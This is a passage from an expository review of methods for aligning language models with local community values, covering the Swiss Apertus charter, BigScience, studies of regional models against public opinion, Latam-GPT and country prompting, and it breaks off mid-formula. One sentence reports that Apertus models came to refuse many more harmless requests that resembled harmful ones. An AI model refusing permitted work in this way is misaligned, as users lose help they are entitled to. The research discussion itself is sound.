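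Deliberation is also slow. The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025, in which 40 people deliberated for four days. That is 160 person-days, not counting the organisers' work. The center also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and found that 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities. EPFL is one of the universities that developed the Swiss model Apertus. The model's developers had written its rules before the assembly and used a much quicker form of consultation.

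### The Swiss AI Charter

A charter is a written set of principles that developers use to judge a model's answers. Its main attraction is that people can read it and object to it, which they can't do with the parameters of a scoring program.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version of the model, describes two procedures for preference training. For uncontroversial requests, the team used an existing scoring program that other developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. The team considered this program unsuitable for moral, political, social and cultural questions, because ready-made preference data doesn't reflect the values of a particular population. For those questions, the team drafted the Swiss AI Charter, which draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity.

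The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. After drafting the articles, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, and asked them whether chatbots should follow each one. The results come from the roughly 143 people who passed an attention check.

| Article | What it asks of the model | "Always" or "definitely" | Agreement, leaving out "unsure" |
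|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear, accurate and useful answers | 75.2% | 99.4% |
| 2 | Verified facts and sound reasoning | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| 3 | Courtesy, fairness and accessibility | 70.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 | Refusing harmful requests | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| 5 | Openness about conflicts between values | 67.6% | 97.5% |
| 6 | Education without licensed professional advice | 61.8% | 92.6% |
| 7 | Support for fair group decisions | 61.0% | 94.9% |
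| 8 | Respect for choice and privacy | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 9 | Attention to long-term effects | 59.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | Human control and independence | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| 11 | Honesty about being an AI | 66.1% | 95.8% |

The report gives average agreement as 97.3%, but its 11 figures average 96.4%. If "unsure" counts as an answer, about 91% of responses were favourable. Support was very high on all of these measures, and the team concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

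That conclusion goes beyond what the survey supports. Hardly anyone would vote against clear and accurate answers, and people in Brazil or Japan might have approved of the same list. Without a comparison group or a rival charter, the survey can't distinguish Swiss values from values that almost everybody accepts in general terms. In Re3Culture, participants' general answers were also poor predictors of what they prioritised in a concrete case.

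In a second task, residents ranked the articles by importance, putting verified facts and sound reasoning first. Group decisions, long-term effects and conflicts between values ranked lower, so the articles most closely connected with Swiss political traditions and with handling disagreement were among those residents considered least important.

The residents could approve or reject the articles but didn't write them. The sample was also too small to represent Switzerland's smaller language groups. Romansh is the main language of about 0.5% of the population, so even a random sample of 143 people would contain, on average, less than one Romansh speaker.

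### How a language model applied the charter

Next, the team turned the charter into a training signal. For each controversial prompt, several language models wrote answers while playing assigned characters, one of which was based on the charter. Apertus itself wrote ten more. The team then gave each answer and the full charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and instructed it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without giving reasons.

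Qwen assigns a probability $p_k$ to each possible rating $k$, and the team used the average

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{9}k\,p_k.$$

An answer with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 would score 7.4. Qwen also compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely. The training algorithm then rewarded an answer according to how many of Apertus's own ten answers it matched or beat.

To check the scores, the team had Qwen make a good answer worse in several steps and tested whether its ratings fell accordingly. This shows Qwen can recognise when answers get worse, including ones it damaged itself. The test provides little evidence that Qwen would apply a clause about consensus as Swiss residents would, because no Swiss residents rated the answers.

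The daughter of the abusive father might ask Apertus whether she has to support him. The model's recommended system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message, contains a short form of the charter. The version on the page *apertus v1.5* from LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, includes steps for handling conflicts between values. The model should acknowledge the conflict, avoid "established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits", choose the least invasive option, preserve as much of each principle as possible, and explain its reasoning.

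Someone who puts personal freedom first would probably think these steps allow the daughter to refuse, while someone who puts family duty first could reply that leaving an old man without support is the established harm. Both would be following the charter. The drafters have therefore left this disagreement for whoever interprets the text to settle, and during training that was Qwen.

The same prompt tells the model to align with "Swiss constitutional values and democratic traditions" and to support local and international perspectives. Apertus's developers trained it on text in over 1,000 languages and hope people will use it well beyond Switzerland. A Yoruba speaker in Ibadan who used it would get answers shaped by principles that a Swiss team wrote and Swiss residents approved.

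In the slides for *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Imanol Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, described Apertus's behaviour as trained without direct human feedback and the charter as the team's "current view" of how models ought to behave. He also criticised the industry because a few people decide in private how models behave. Apertus has published its charter, but only a small number of people wrote it. The 2025 report promised that other institutions and communities would help to refine the text.

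### What changed in version 1.5

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, and the charter became the Apertus Charter. The main change was in how the team applied the text. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by Public AI, which hosts the model internationally, promised stronger adherence to the charter. The new technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), refers readers to the first release for the charter itself and mentions no public drafting in its account of the charter training.

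Under the new method, Apertus answers a prompt. A newer Qwen model reads the answer and the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The algorithm then works out how likely each word of the original answer would have been if Apertus had seen that advice along with the prompt. It trains Apertus towards those probabilities without the advice. If the answer told the daughter that she "must" forgive her father, and Qwen advised leaving the choice to her, the word "must" would become less likely next time.

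Written advice contains reasons, unlike a rating from 1 to 9. But the reasons were generated by Qwen, and the prompts came from an English-language safety dataset. Xu and colleagues also tried PRISM's more international prompts and found that the safety prompts worked better. The final set had 8,354 prompts, and training took two hours.

This stage raised the smaller model's score on the team's charter test by 9.9 points. The previous stage had raised it by 22.5 points, although the judge rated answers only for helpfulness, without being given the charter. So most of what the test measures may be ordinary answer quality, which is covered by Articles 1 to 3. A high charter score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything distinctively Swiss.

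The engineers also had to decide how to weigh the charter against other goals. Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when it used Qwen's advice (winning 73.2% of comparisons against 67.4%), but its mathematics scores fell by about 3%. The team chose Qwen's advice. It left the charter stage out of the larger model because the stage had damaged that model's mathematics in early tests. After the release, the team traced the damage to a configuration error. Once the error was fixed, the stage improved the larger model's charter score by only 2.4%.

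As preference training went on, both models also refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Residents had strongly supported an article on preventing harm, but nobody had asked them how many useful answers they would give up to prevent it. The engineers would have learned more from a survey about such trade-offs than from one about each principle separately.

### The BigScience charter

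BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand volunteer researchers, released the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022. Its members also wrote an ethical charter, mainly to guide their own work, in which they committed to values such as inclusivity, openness and reproducibility. They acknowledged that their values differ and borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist without one having to override the others.

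BigScience did not train BLOOM to give answers that a judge had scored against this charter. The charter influenced users through a licence that restricts what they may do with the model, for instance by forbidding its use for medical advice. The two charters therefore deal with different disagreements:

| | Apertus | BigScience |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it guides | The model's | The researchers' |
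| Who wrote it | The project team | Members of the collaboration |
| How it takes effect | A language model judges answers | Members' commitment and a licence |
| Main weakness | The judge decides what vague clauses mean | It leaves the model's own answers open |

BigScience's approach let people with different moral views build BLOOM together without first agreeing on how it should answer questions about family duty. That was easier because BLOOM was only a base model. A team building a chatbot has to train it on some kind of answer, so the team can't leave the disagreement unresolved for as long.

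### Keeping every person's judgement

A project can also publish every annotator's judgements instead of merging them, as Community Alignment does for its shared prompts. If the 1,100 votes in the voting example were published this way, a later developer could work out the result under all three rules, or regroup the annotators by age or religion and see whether the result changes.

A model still has to respond, so somebody has to choose how to combine the records. Gordon and colleagues (2022) made that choice explicit in *Jury Learning*. Their system predicts how each annotator would label a comment and lets the developer pick a "jury" with a chosen mix of people, whose predicted votes decide the outcome. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications. The system keeps dissenting views available, but it gives power over the outcome to whoever selects the jury, who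 may work for the developer.

Individual records also raise a privacy problem in a small community. If a record gives a Hula speaker's age, sex and village along with an unpopular opinion about supporting parents, neighbours might be able to work out who the speaker is.

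## Do locally trained models express local values?

A country could try to avoid these disputes by having local developers train its own model on local text. The model might then pick up local values without anyone having to vote on them or write a charter. The most direct test of this idea, a study of India, found almost no sign that it works. Several studies of Chinese, Arabic and French models found that a model's origin matters, but most didn't compare the models with what the public believes.

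### Six Indian models

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global models (GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Gemma, Cohere's Aya and two versions of Llama). All except GPT-4o are fairly small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Four of the Indian models are adapted from global models in the comparison, so the researchers could also check what the adaptation had changed.

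They used four benchmark tasks, two about values and two about everyday practices:

| Task | Questions | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural map | 10 from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in your life | National averages |
| Opinions | 94 from Pew's international surveys, all ones on which Indians and Americans differ | Each country's spread of answers |
| Cultural knowledge | 46 multiple-choice questions about India, 20 about the US | Answers that local annotators verified |
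| Etiquette | 29 short scenes set in India, and others set in the US | Judgements from community interviews |

India is on the traditional and survival sides of the cultural map's two Inglehart–Welzel scales, and none of the 12 models was in that quarter of the map. With ordinary English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any Indian model was, so an average American's answers would have been a better guide to Indian values than the Indian models' answers.

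The researchers also told the models to answer as an average person in India. This moved the global models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian models only about 6%. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly by moving them towards the United States, which also brought them nearer to India. Of the Indian models, Sarvam-M came closest. But Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built on, was closer still, so the Indian training doesn't explain Sarvam-M's result.

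### Measuring which way a model leans

For the opinion questions, Agarwal and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers. They defined the similarity of two distributions as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical. A model's tilt on a question is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Sim}(\text{model},\text{India})-\mathrm{Sim}(\text{model},\text{US})}{1-\mathrm{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}.$$

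Suppose a model's similarity to Indian opinion is 0.45, its similarity to American opinion is 0.58, and the two populations' similarity to each other is 0.55 (these numbers are invented). The numerator is 0.45 − 0.58 = −0.13. Dividing by 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 gives −0.29, so the model leans towards the US by 29% of the maximum.

The difference is divided by the distance between India and the US because a difference of 0.13 means more on a question where the two countries nearly agree. Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's distances from the two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries. The scale therefore runs from −1, for a model that answers exactly as Americans do, to +1, for one that answers exactly as Indians do.

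With ordinary prompts, no model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that had done best on the cultural map, leaned 22% towards the US, further than its base model. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards the US. The other three Indian models scored close to zero. When the researchers asked in Hindi, two of those three leaned towards India, Aryabhatta by 7% and Gajendra by 4%. GPT-4o isn't in this test because the method requires the model's internal probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide in the necessary form.

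A score near zero can come from a model that has balanced views, resembles neither population, or answers almost at random. Airavata and Gajendra, two of the three near-neutral models, were close to guessing on the etiquette task, so their scores may not reflect any views.

One of the 94 questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Llama 3.1 | Sarvam-M |
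|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | under 1% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 99% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

On these rounded figures, Sarvam-M's tilt is about −0.7. But the model doesn't represent Americans very well either, since more than a third of them chose something other than "very bad". Both models almost always give one answer to a question on which both publics are divided. The measure counts this as a lean towards whichever country gives that answer more often, so part of what looks like an American outlook may just be a tendency to give one answer.

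It is also unclear whether developers should want to close this gap. Agarwal and colleagues count it as a failure when a regional model doesn't match Indian opinion. That seems right for questions about drinking alcohol, for example, but many people who want an Indian model would not want it to praise military rule 30% of the time. A developer who decides not to match public opinion on military rule is making a value judgement, which can't be based on a survey score alone.

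### What adaptation changed

For the knowledge questions, the researchers compared four Indian models with their bases. The figures are the share of correct answers:

| Base and adapted model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.74 |
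| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.87 |

Three of the four models scored lower on questions about India after developers adapted them for the country. The test has only 46 questions, so some of these changes are less impressive than they look. Gajendra's score fell by the equivalent of between five and six questions, and Sarvam-M's by about one. Agarwal and colleagues report even Sarvam-M's fall as statistically significant, apparently because they put each question to each model 120 times and counted every repetition. Repetition reduces the noise in a model's answer to a given question, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions about India. The table does support the conclusion that adaptation brought no large gain.

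All 12 models also did better on the American questions than on the Indian ones. This is weaker evidence because the 20 American questions may have been easier.

The etiquette task produced the largest change. When the prompt named only the country, Mistral 3.1 labeled 61% of the Indian scenes correctly and Sarvam-M labeled 35% correctly. Guessing would get 33% right on average. In one scene, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral 3.1 correctly labeled this as not acceptable, but Sarvam-M labeled it as acceptable.

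Sarvam-M does better in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), scoring 60% on cultural nuance, ahead of some larger general models. *Inspect India Evals* concludes that models need fine-tuning on Indian languages to learn Indian culture. However, a small Llama model graded the cultural answers. Sarvam-M's lead over other companies' models is also compatible with the result in *Fluent but Foreign*, since Sarvam-M was built on a base model that already contained a lot of information about India.

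To test whether this matters in ordinary use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote without suggestions, while the others saw suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M after the researchers told it the user was Indian.

Without that instruction, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. But it usually suggested Diwali as a festival, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. With the instruction, all the first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

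The finished texts differed much less than the suggestions. On a scale where 1 is identical, texts written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to those that Indians wrote alone, compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o. Participants could reject a suggestion, and presumably did when it didn't match what they wanted to write.

### Models that resemble their makers

The Indian result is more surprising because other researchers have found clear differences between models from different countries. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) compared two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) with two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5). The researchers collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked each model to argue both sides and then agree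 or disagree. They scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions.

The American models tended to agree with banning unpaid internships, which counts as a low tolerance for unequal power, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the two groups differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in surveys. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were built.

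That comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. Agreeing and disagreeing with a statement earn opposite scores, so the groups were almost bound to end up far apart. The direction of the difference is still informative, but its size isn't. When the researchers included all the relevant statements, the pattern was much weaker. On tolerance for unequal power, scored from −2 to +2, the American models averaged −0.31 and the Chinese models −0.24, while the two American models differed from each other by 0.42. Qwen matched Chinese survey results well, but DeepSeek looked more like an American model on several dimensions.

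An older study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), is more convincing about differences between regions, partly because it didn't ask the models for their opinions. The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations, then showed each description to the model that had written it and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the figure.

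Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. They rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups lower than Western models did. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably, while American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians more favourably. Both the language of the prompt and the model's origin affected the ratings, usually in the same direction.

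Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, though, and not with the public in each region. A model can reflect where it was made without representing the people who live there. Their title refers to the "creators" of the models, and a company's views can differ from those of its country. A Chinese model's cool description of a Hong Kong activist might reflect what most people in Chengdu think, but it might also reflect the newspapers in its training text or what its developers thought they could safely release.

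A model's local origin also doesn't always have the effect its supporters expect. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) tested whether models describe the Middle East in ways the critic Edward Said called Orientalist, such as treating the region as one uniform culture or explaining its politics by religion while explaining Western politics by institutions. Across 280 conversations, Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi, scored 2.18 and GPT-4 scored 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is the most Orientalist.

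Falcon3-7B's worse score may be due more to its small size than to its origin. Claude assigned the scores, and no independent human coders checked them. In one conversation about how citizens take part in political debate, Falcon scored much better than GPT-4 (0.43 against 2.57). The overall result is weak evidence that Falcon is worse, but it counts against the assumption that building a model in the region is enough to prevent the problem.

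### Knowledge in the home language

Some of the best evidence that a model's origin matters concerns knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 80 models questions about local culture in 13 languages, then asked the same questions in English, to find out whether the local language or English gives better access to what a model knows about, for example, Greek customs.

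Raw scores can't answer this, because most models understand English better than Greek. A model could therefore do worse in Greek even if Greek helped it recall Greek customs. The researchers also asked questions that have nothing to do with culture, and used the difference between languages on those to estimate plain language ability:

$$\text{knowledge gap}=\underbrace{(\theta^{\text{culture}}_{\text{local}}-\theta^{\text{culture}}_{\text{English}})}_{\text{local gap}}-\underbrace{(\theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{local}}-\theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{English}})}_{\text{general gap}}.$$

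Each $\theta$ is the model's ability on one kind of question in one language, estimated with a simpler form of the item response theory that Marivate recommends for saving annotators' time. The general gap was negative for every model and language shown, meaning that English had the advantage on ordinary questions. But the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases.

Models from a region had an extra advantage in its language. The table gives the local gap, which shows how much better a model did on cultural questions in the local language than in English:

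| Where developers built the models | Language | Models from there | Other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (6 models) | Chinese | +1.07 | +0.28 | +0.79 |
| United Arab Emirates (2) | Arabic | +0.82 | −0.12 | +0.94 |
| France (3) | French | +0.70 | +0.38 | +0.32 |

These numbers are on a log-odds scale. If a model would answer a question correctly half the time in English, a gap of +1.07 means it would answer correctly about 74% of the time in Chinese, and a gap of +0.28 means about 57%.

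These differences are sizeable, but they come from very few models and compare each model only with itself. A Chinese model could have a large gap because it is good in Chinese or because it is poor in English, and in either case the gap doesn't show whether it knows more about China than GPT-5.4 does. Weak English is unlikely to be the only explanation, because the knowledge gap, which adjusts for general language ability, was also larger for models from the region, by 0.70 for Chinese, 0.60 for Arabic and 0.30 for French. But all the questions have correct answers, so they test knowledge rather than values, and a model can know what people eat at a Chinese funeral without sharing local views on how to treat the dead.

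### Regional models in East Asia

The Re3Culture dataset of people's values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore allows a more direct comparison. Yao and colleagues gave five regional models and nine large general models the same questionnaires and situations as the human participants. The regional models were LLM-jp and Swallow for Japan, EXAONE and A.X for South Korea, and SEA-LION for Southeast Asia. The general models came from American and Chinese companies and included GPT-5.5, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.

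All the models, regional and general, were much further from the human results than random groups of participants were. Instructing a model to play a member of the culture narrowed the gap but did not close it. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because each random group was drawn from the same sample it was compared with and so was bound to resemble it. A second sample of people would make a fairer test. Even so, a regional model that had absorbed its country's values should have come closer to the human results than the general models did, and Yao and colleagues report none that did.

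When models did play members of a culture, their answers came closer to what people believe their community values than to what people value themselves. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A model can reflect a culture's view of itself fairly well without reflecting the values of many of its members. Yao and colleagues warn that a developer's location is not itself evidence that its model represents the population there.

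### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT, Latin America's largest attempt at a regional model, shows how a project can improve a model's local knowledge without anyone learning much about the model's values. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, which involves 15 countries, more than 200 collaborators and 33 institutional partnerships, according to Rivero (2026) in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. At the launch in February 2026, Chile's president at the time, Gabriel Boric, said that the region was defending its identity and its "right to exist". CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, gave a more practical reason, saying that if a Latin American school asks a foreign model for an example, it will probably get George Washington.

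The released Latam-GPT model started as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained in the United States, although its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes an initiative to develop a model "built entirely in the region", from pre-training onwards. CENIA's team continued Llama's pre-training on about 230 billion words of regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages, used with permission, and then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. That is far more text than AMALIA's developers added for European Portuguese. Rivero puts Latam-GPT's initial funding at only about $550,000, not counting a $10 million supercomputing centre at a Chilean university.

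The project released the weights on 1 June 2026 without any benchmark results. An independent researcher then ran some tests in Spanish and published them in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. The comparison included Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1, which has the same base, and two newer and smaller models. The figures are percentages, except for EQ-Bench, which has its own scale of 0 to 100:

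| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (judging emotions) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

Latam-GPT did best on CHOCLO, which has 104,847 questions about food, wildlife, geography, traditions and public figures. Its 1.9-point lead over Llama is small, but with so many questions it is unlikely to be luck. The test may favor Latam-GPT, though, because both come from the same project. On Trueque, which people reviewed, Latam-GPT beat Llama by 13 questions out of 500, which could be chance, and Google's Gemma 4 did much better than both.

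CENIA's model gained local knowledge but scored almost 16 points lower than Llama on academic subjects. The most likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities when developers train it on new material. The researcher can't confirm this without the version of the model from before instruction training, which CENIA hasn't released. Sarvam-M's results in India show a similar loss, but no gain in local knowledge.

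None of these tests measured values. Latam-GPT might be more accurate than Llama about a Peruvian festival and still give the same advice to a woman in Lima whose parents want her to live at home until she marries. There is also unlikely to be a single Latin American view on this, since opinion varies so much within one country, let alone across 20.

### Why the results conflict

Many people's first explanation is that adapted models keep the outlook of the foreign base, and that only a model trained from scratch can be truly local. The evidence fits this only in part:

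| Model | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (India) | Mistral 3.1 | Leaned towards US opinion, more than its base |
| Krutrim-2 (India) | Apparently from scratch | Leaned towards US opinion |
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Slightly more regional knowledge |
| Krikri and Meltemi (Greece), Bielik (Poland) | Adapted from existing models | Larger knowledge gap in favour of the home language |
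| PersianMind, AceGPT (Arabic) | Adapted from existing models | Slightly smaller knowledge gap than general models |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | From scratch | Close to Chinese survey results |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | DeepSeek's own base | Closer to American models on several dimensions |

The foreign base does not seem to be the whole problem. If it were, Krutrim-2 should have leaned towards India, and Qwen and DeepSeek should have looked more alike. The Greek and Polish results also show that adaptation can improve access to local knowledge. But Krutrim-2 is a single case, and Agarwal and colleagues say only that it "seems" to have no foreign base.

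The amount of local text is a more likely explanation, because Chinese developers have an enormous supply of it and most Indian languages have little. Shahid similarly proposes that origin matters only when the training data is largely cut off from Western text. Any model that works well in English has to learn from English writing, and will take on some of its assumptions. This could explain why models for India, where English is widely used online, differ so little from global ones. It is less able to explain why DeepSeek and Qwen gave different results, since both draw on Chinese text. *The Masked Advantage* also found that the amount of digital text in a language strongly affected general ability in that language but had no clear relation to the knowledge gap.

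Agarwal and colleagues put much of the blame on borrowed training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Hindi. A translated request for Thanksgiving recipes, for example, would teach a model the Hindi word for "turkey" but not what Indians cook for guests. Outside India, the developers of AMALIA and Apertus also relied on foreign models in the later stages of training. But borrowed data doesn't fully explain the Indian results. All three Hindi models used translated data, yet Nanda leaned towards the US while Airavata and Gajendra were close to neutral.

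Negru and colleagues think developers are unlikely to deliberately skew text on the scale of the web. They too suspect that values enter later in training, when developers teach a model how to answer. They didn't test this, but it would explain how two Chinese companies with access to similar text could produce such different models.

The findings also conflict partly because the studies measured different things, namely knowledge, the developers' outlook and the public's values. *The Masked Advantage* and the Latam-GPT tests found gains in knowledge. Buyl and colleagues found differences in outlook between developers' regions. Only the Indian study, Re3Culture, and Negru and colleagues compared models with people's values. Of these, only Negru and colleagues found a match, and they used four models and a favourable selection of statements.

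Models can also answer differently when they have to pick an option than when they write freely, and small changes to a prompt can shift the result, as *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier surveys of models. This is a reason to be careful with Sarvam-M's exact score of 22%, but less of a reason to doubt the general finding, because the researchers varied the order of the options and the free writing supported the same conclusion.

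The most plausible interpretation is that local text mainly adds language and facts, while a model's opinions depend more on how its developers train it to answer. This is still a guess because none of these studies tested it. A test would need to start with one base model and one collection of local text, fine-tune several versions on different instructions, such as translated ones and ones that local people wrote, and compare the results with a survey.

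### Newer models trained from scratch

The Indian study covers models up to about 2025 and reports that India had no very large model of its own to test. That is no longer true. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a new Tamil model trained from scratch and lists several other Indian models built the same way. They include Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and Param-1, a smaller model that the Indian project BharatGen trained on Hindi and English.

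Testing these models could settle whether the foreign base was the problem, but their developers have mostly measured other things. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam reports results on Indian users' preferences between answers and, for its 30-billion-parameter model, on exam-style knowledge. BharatGen reports results on cultural knowledge, comprehension and reasoning. None of the listed tests compares a model's answers with a survey of Indian values. The preference test comes closest, but participants' comments in PRISM showed that people often prefer an answer because it's helpful or well written.

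Running the 94 opinion questions on Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model would take little compute compared with training it. If its answers were still closest to those of US respondents, a foreign base model would be an unlikely explanation. If they were closest to those of Indian respondents, researchers would next need to check which Indians they matched, because the survey treats a country of more than a billion people as one population.

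### Hardly any of these models were community-led

Almost all of this evidence concerns models from companies, universities and state-backed institutes. Sarvam and Krutrim are companies, and nothing in the Indian study suggests that ordinary speakers helped set the goals for any of the six models. Latam-GPT comes nearest to shared control, but its partners are institutions. Including Quechua in the training text doesn't by itself give Quechua speakers a say in how the model answers.

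We therefore can't infer much from the poor results about what would happen if a community decided how its own chatbot should respond. The community-led projects with the best records, such as Te Hiku Media's, have built speech and translation tools, which don't give advice about parents or opinions about military rule. A community-led chatbot might do better, because its makers could reject translated instructions and would hear from neighbours who disliked its answers. But it might also have the same problems, since a small project would almost certainly have to start from somebody else's model and would have few people to correct it.

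## Which methods bring a model closer to a community, and at what cost?

Building a model locally has rarely been enough to give it local values, so some researchers have tried to adjust existing models more directly. They have named a country in the prompt, fine-tuned models on people's survey answers, and trained models to avoid answers that are harmful in a particular culture. Each method has had some success, but success often means matching a country's most typical answer, and a model can improve at that while getting worse for people whose views aren't typical.

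### Country prompting

Country prompting needs the fewest resources of these methods because it involves no training. In the Indian study, it moved global models closer to Indian values than it moved Indian models. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models and more countries. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, using 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic and Jordan. They asked each question in the local language with four different prompts. For Jordan, one prompt contained only the question, and the others added "I am from Jordan", told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked how someone from Jordan would answer.

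Each model answered each version once, which gave 4 × 4 × 13 × 101 = 21,008 responses. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the survey respondents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for the model's answer to the plain question in English. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model, with negative numbers where it moved further away:

| Model | Question only, in the local language | "I am from…" | Answer as if from the country | Predict a person's answer | Questions answered with the prediction prompt |
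|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts gave nearly the same result. The prediction prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers by about 21%, but Claude's by only 6%. Gemini's gain looks slightly larger than GPT-5.4's, but Gemini refused or hedged on many more questions, especially in Arabic, and the score excludes those questions.

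Using the local language without naming a country made three of the four models slightly worse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports a similar drop in nearly all of 26 models when researchers switched from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish, even in models specialised for Arabic. *The Masked Advantage* found that, after correcting for models' weaker general ability in a local language, using that language helps them recall cultural facts. The other two studies didn't make this correction, so their results don't contradict it.

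The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for questions about religion. For Great Britain, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010, and Qwen's answers moved away from those of British, Canadian and American respondents. The models also did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far too much trust in India and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The models seem to reproduce the best-known contrasts between countries, such as that Jordanians are more religious than Britons, but few of the finer differences.

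Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three regional models, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at prediction. On India, the Hindi model Airavata gained 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. But the regional models are much smaller. The score also measures improvement over a model's own plain English answer, so a regional model that already answered as Indians do would have little room to improve.

The way the researchers measured distance also affects what a good score means. For a question with $K$ ordered answers, the distance between a model's answer $x$ and the population is

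$$d(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}h_k\,|k-x|,$$

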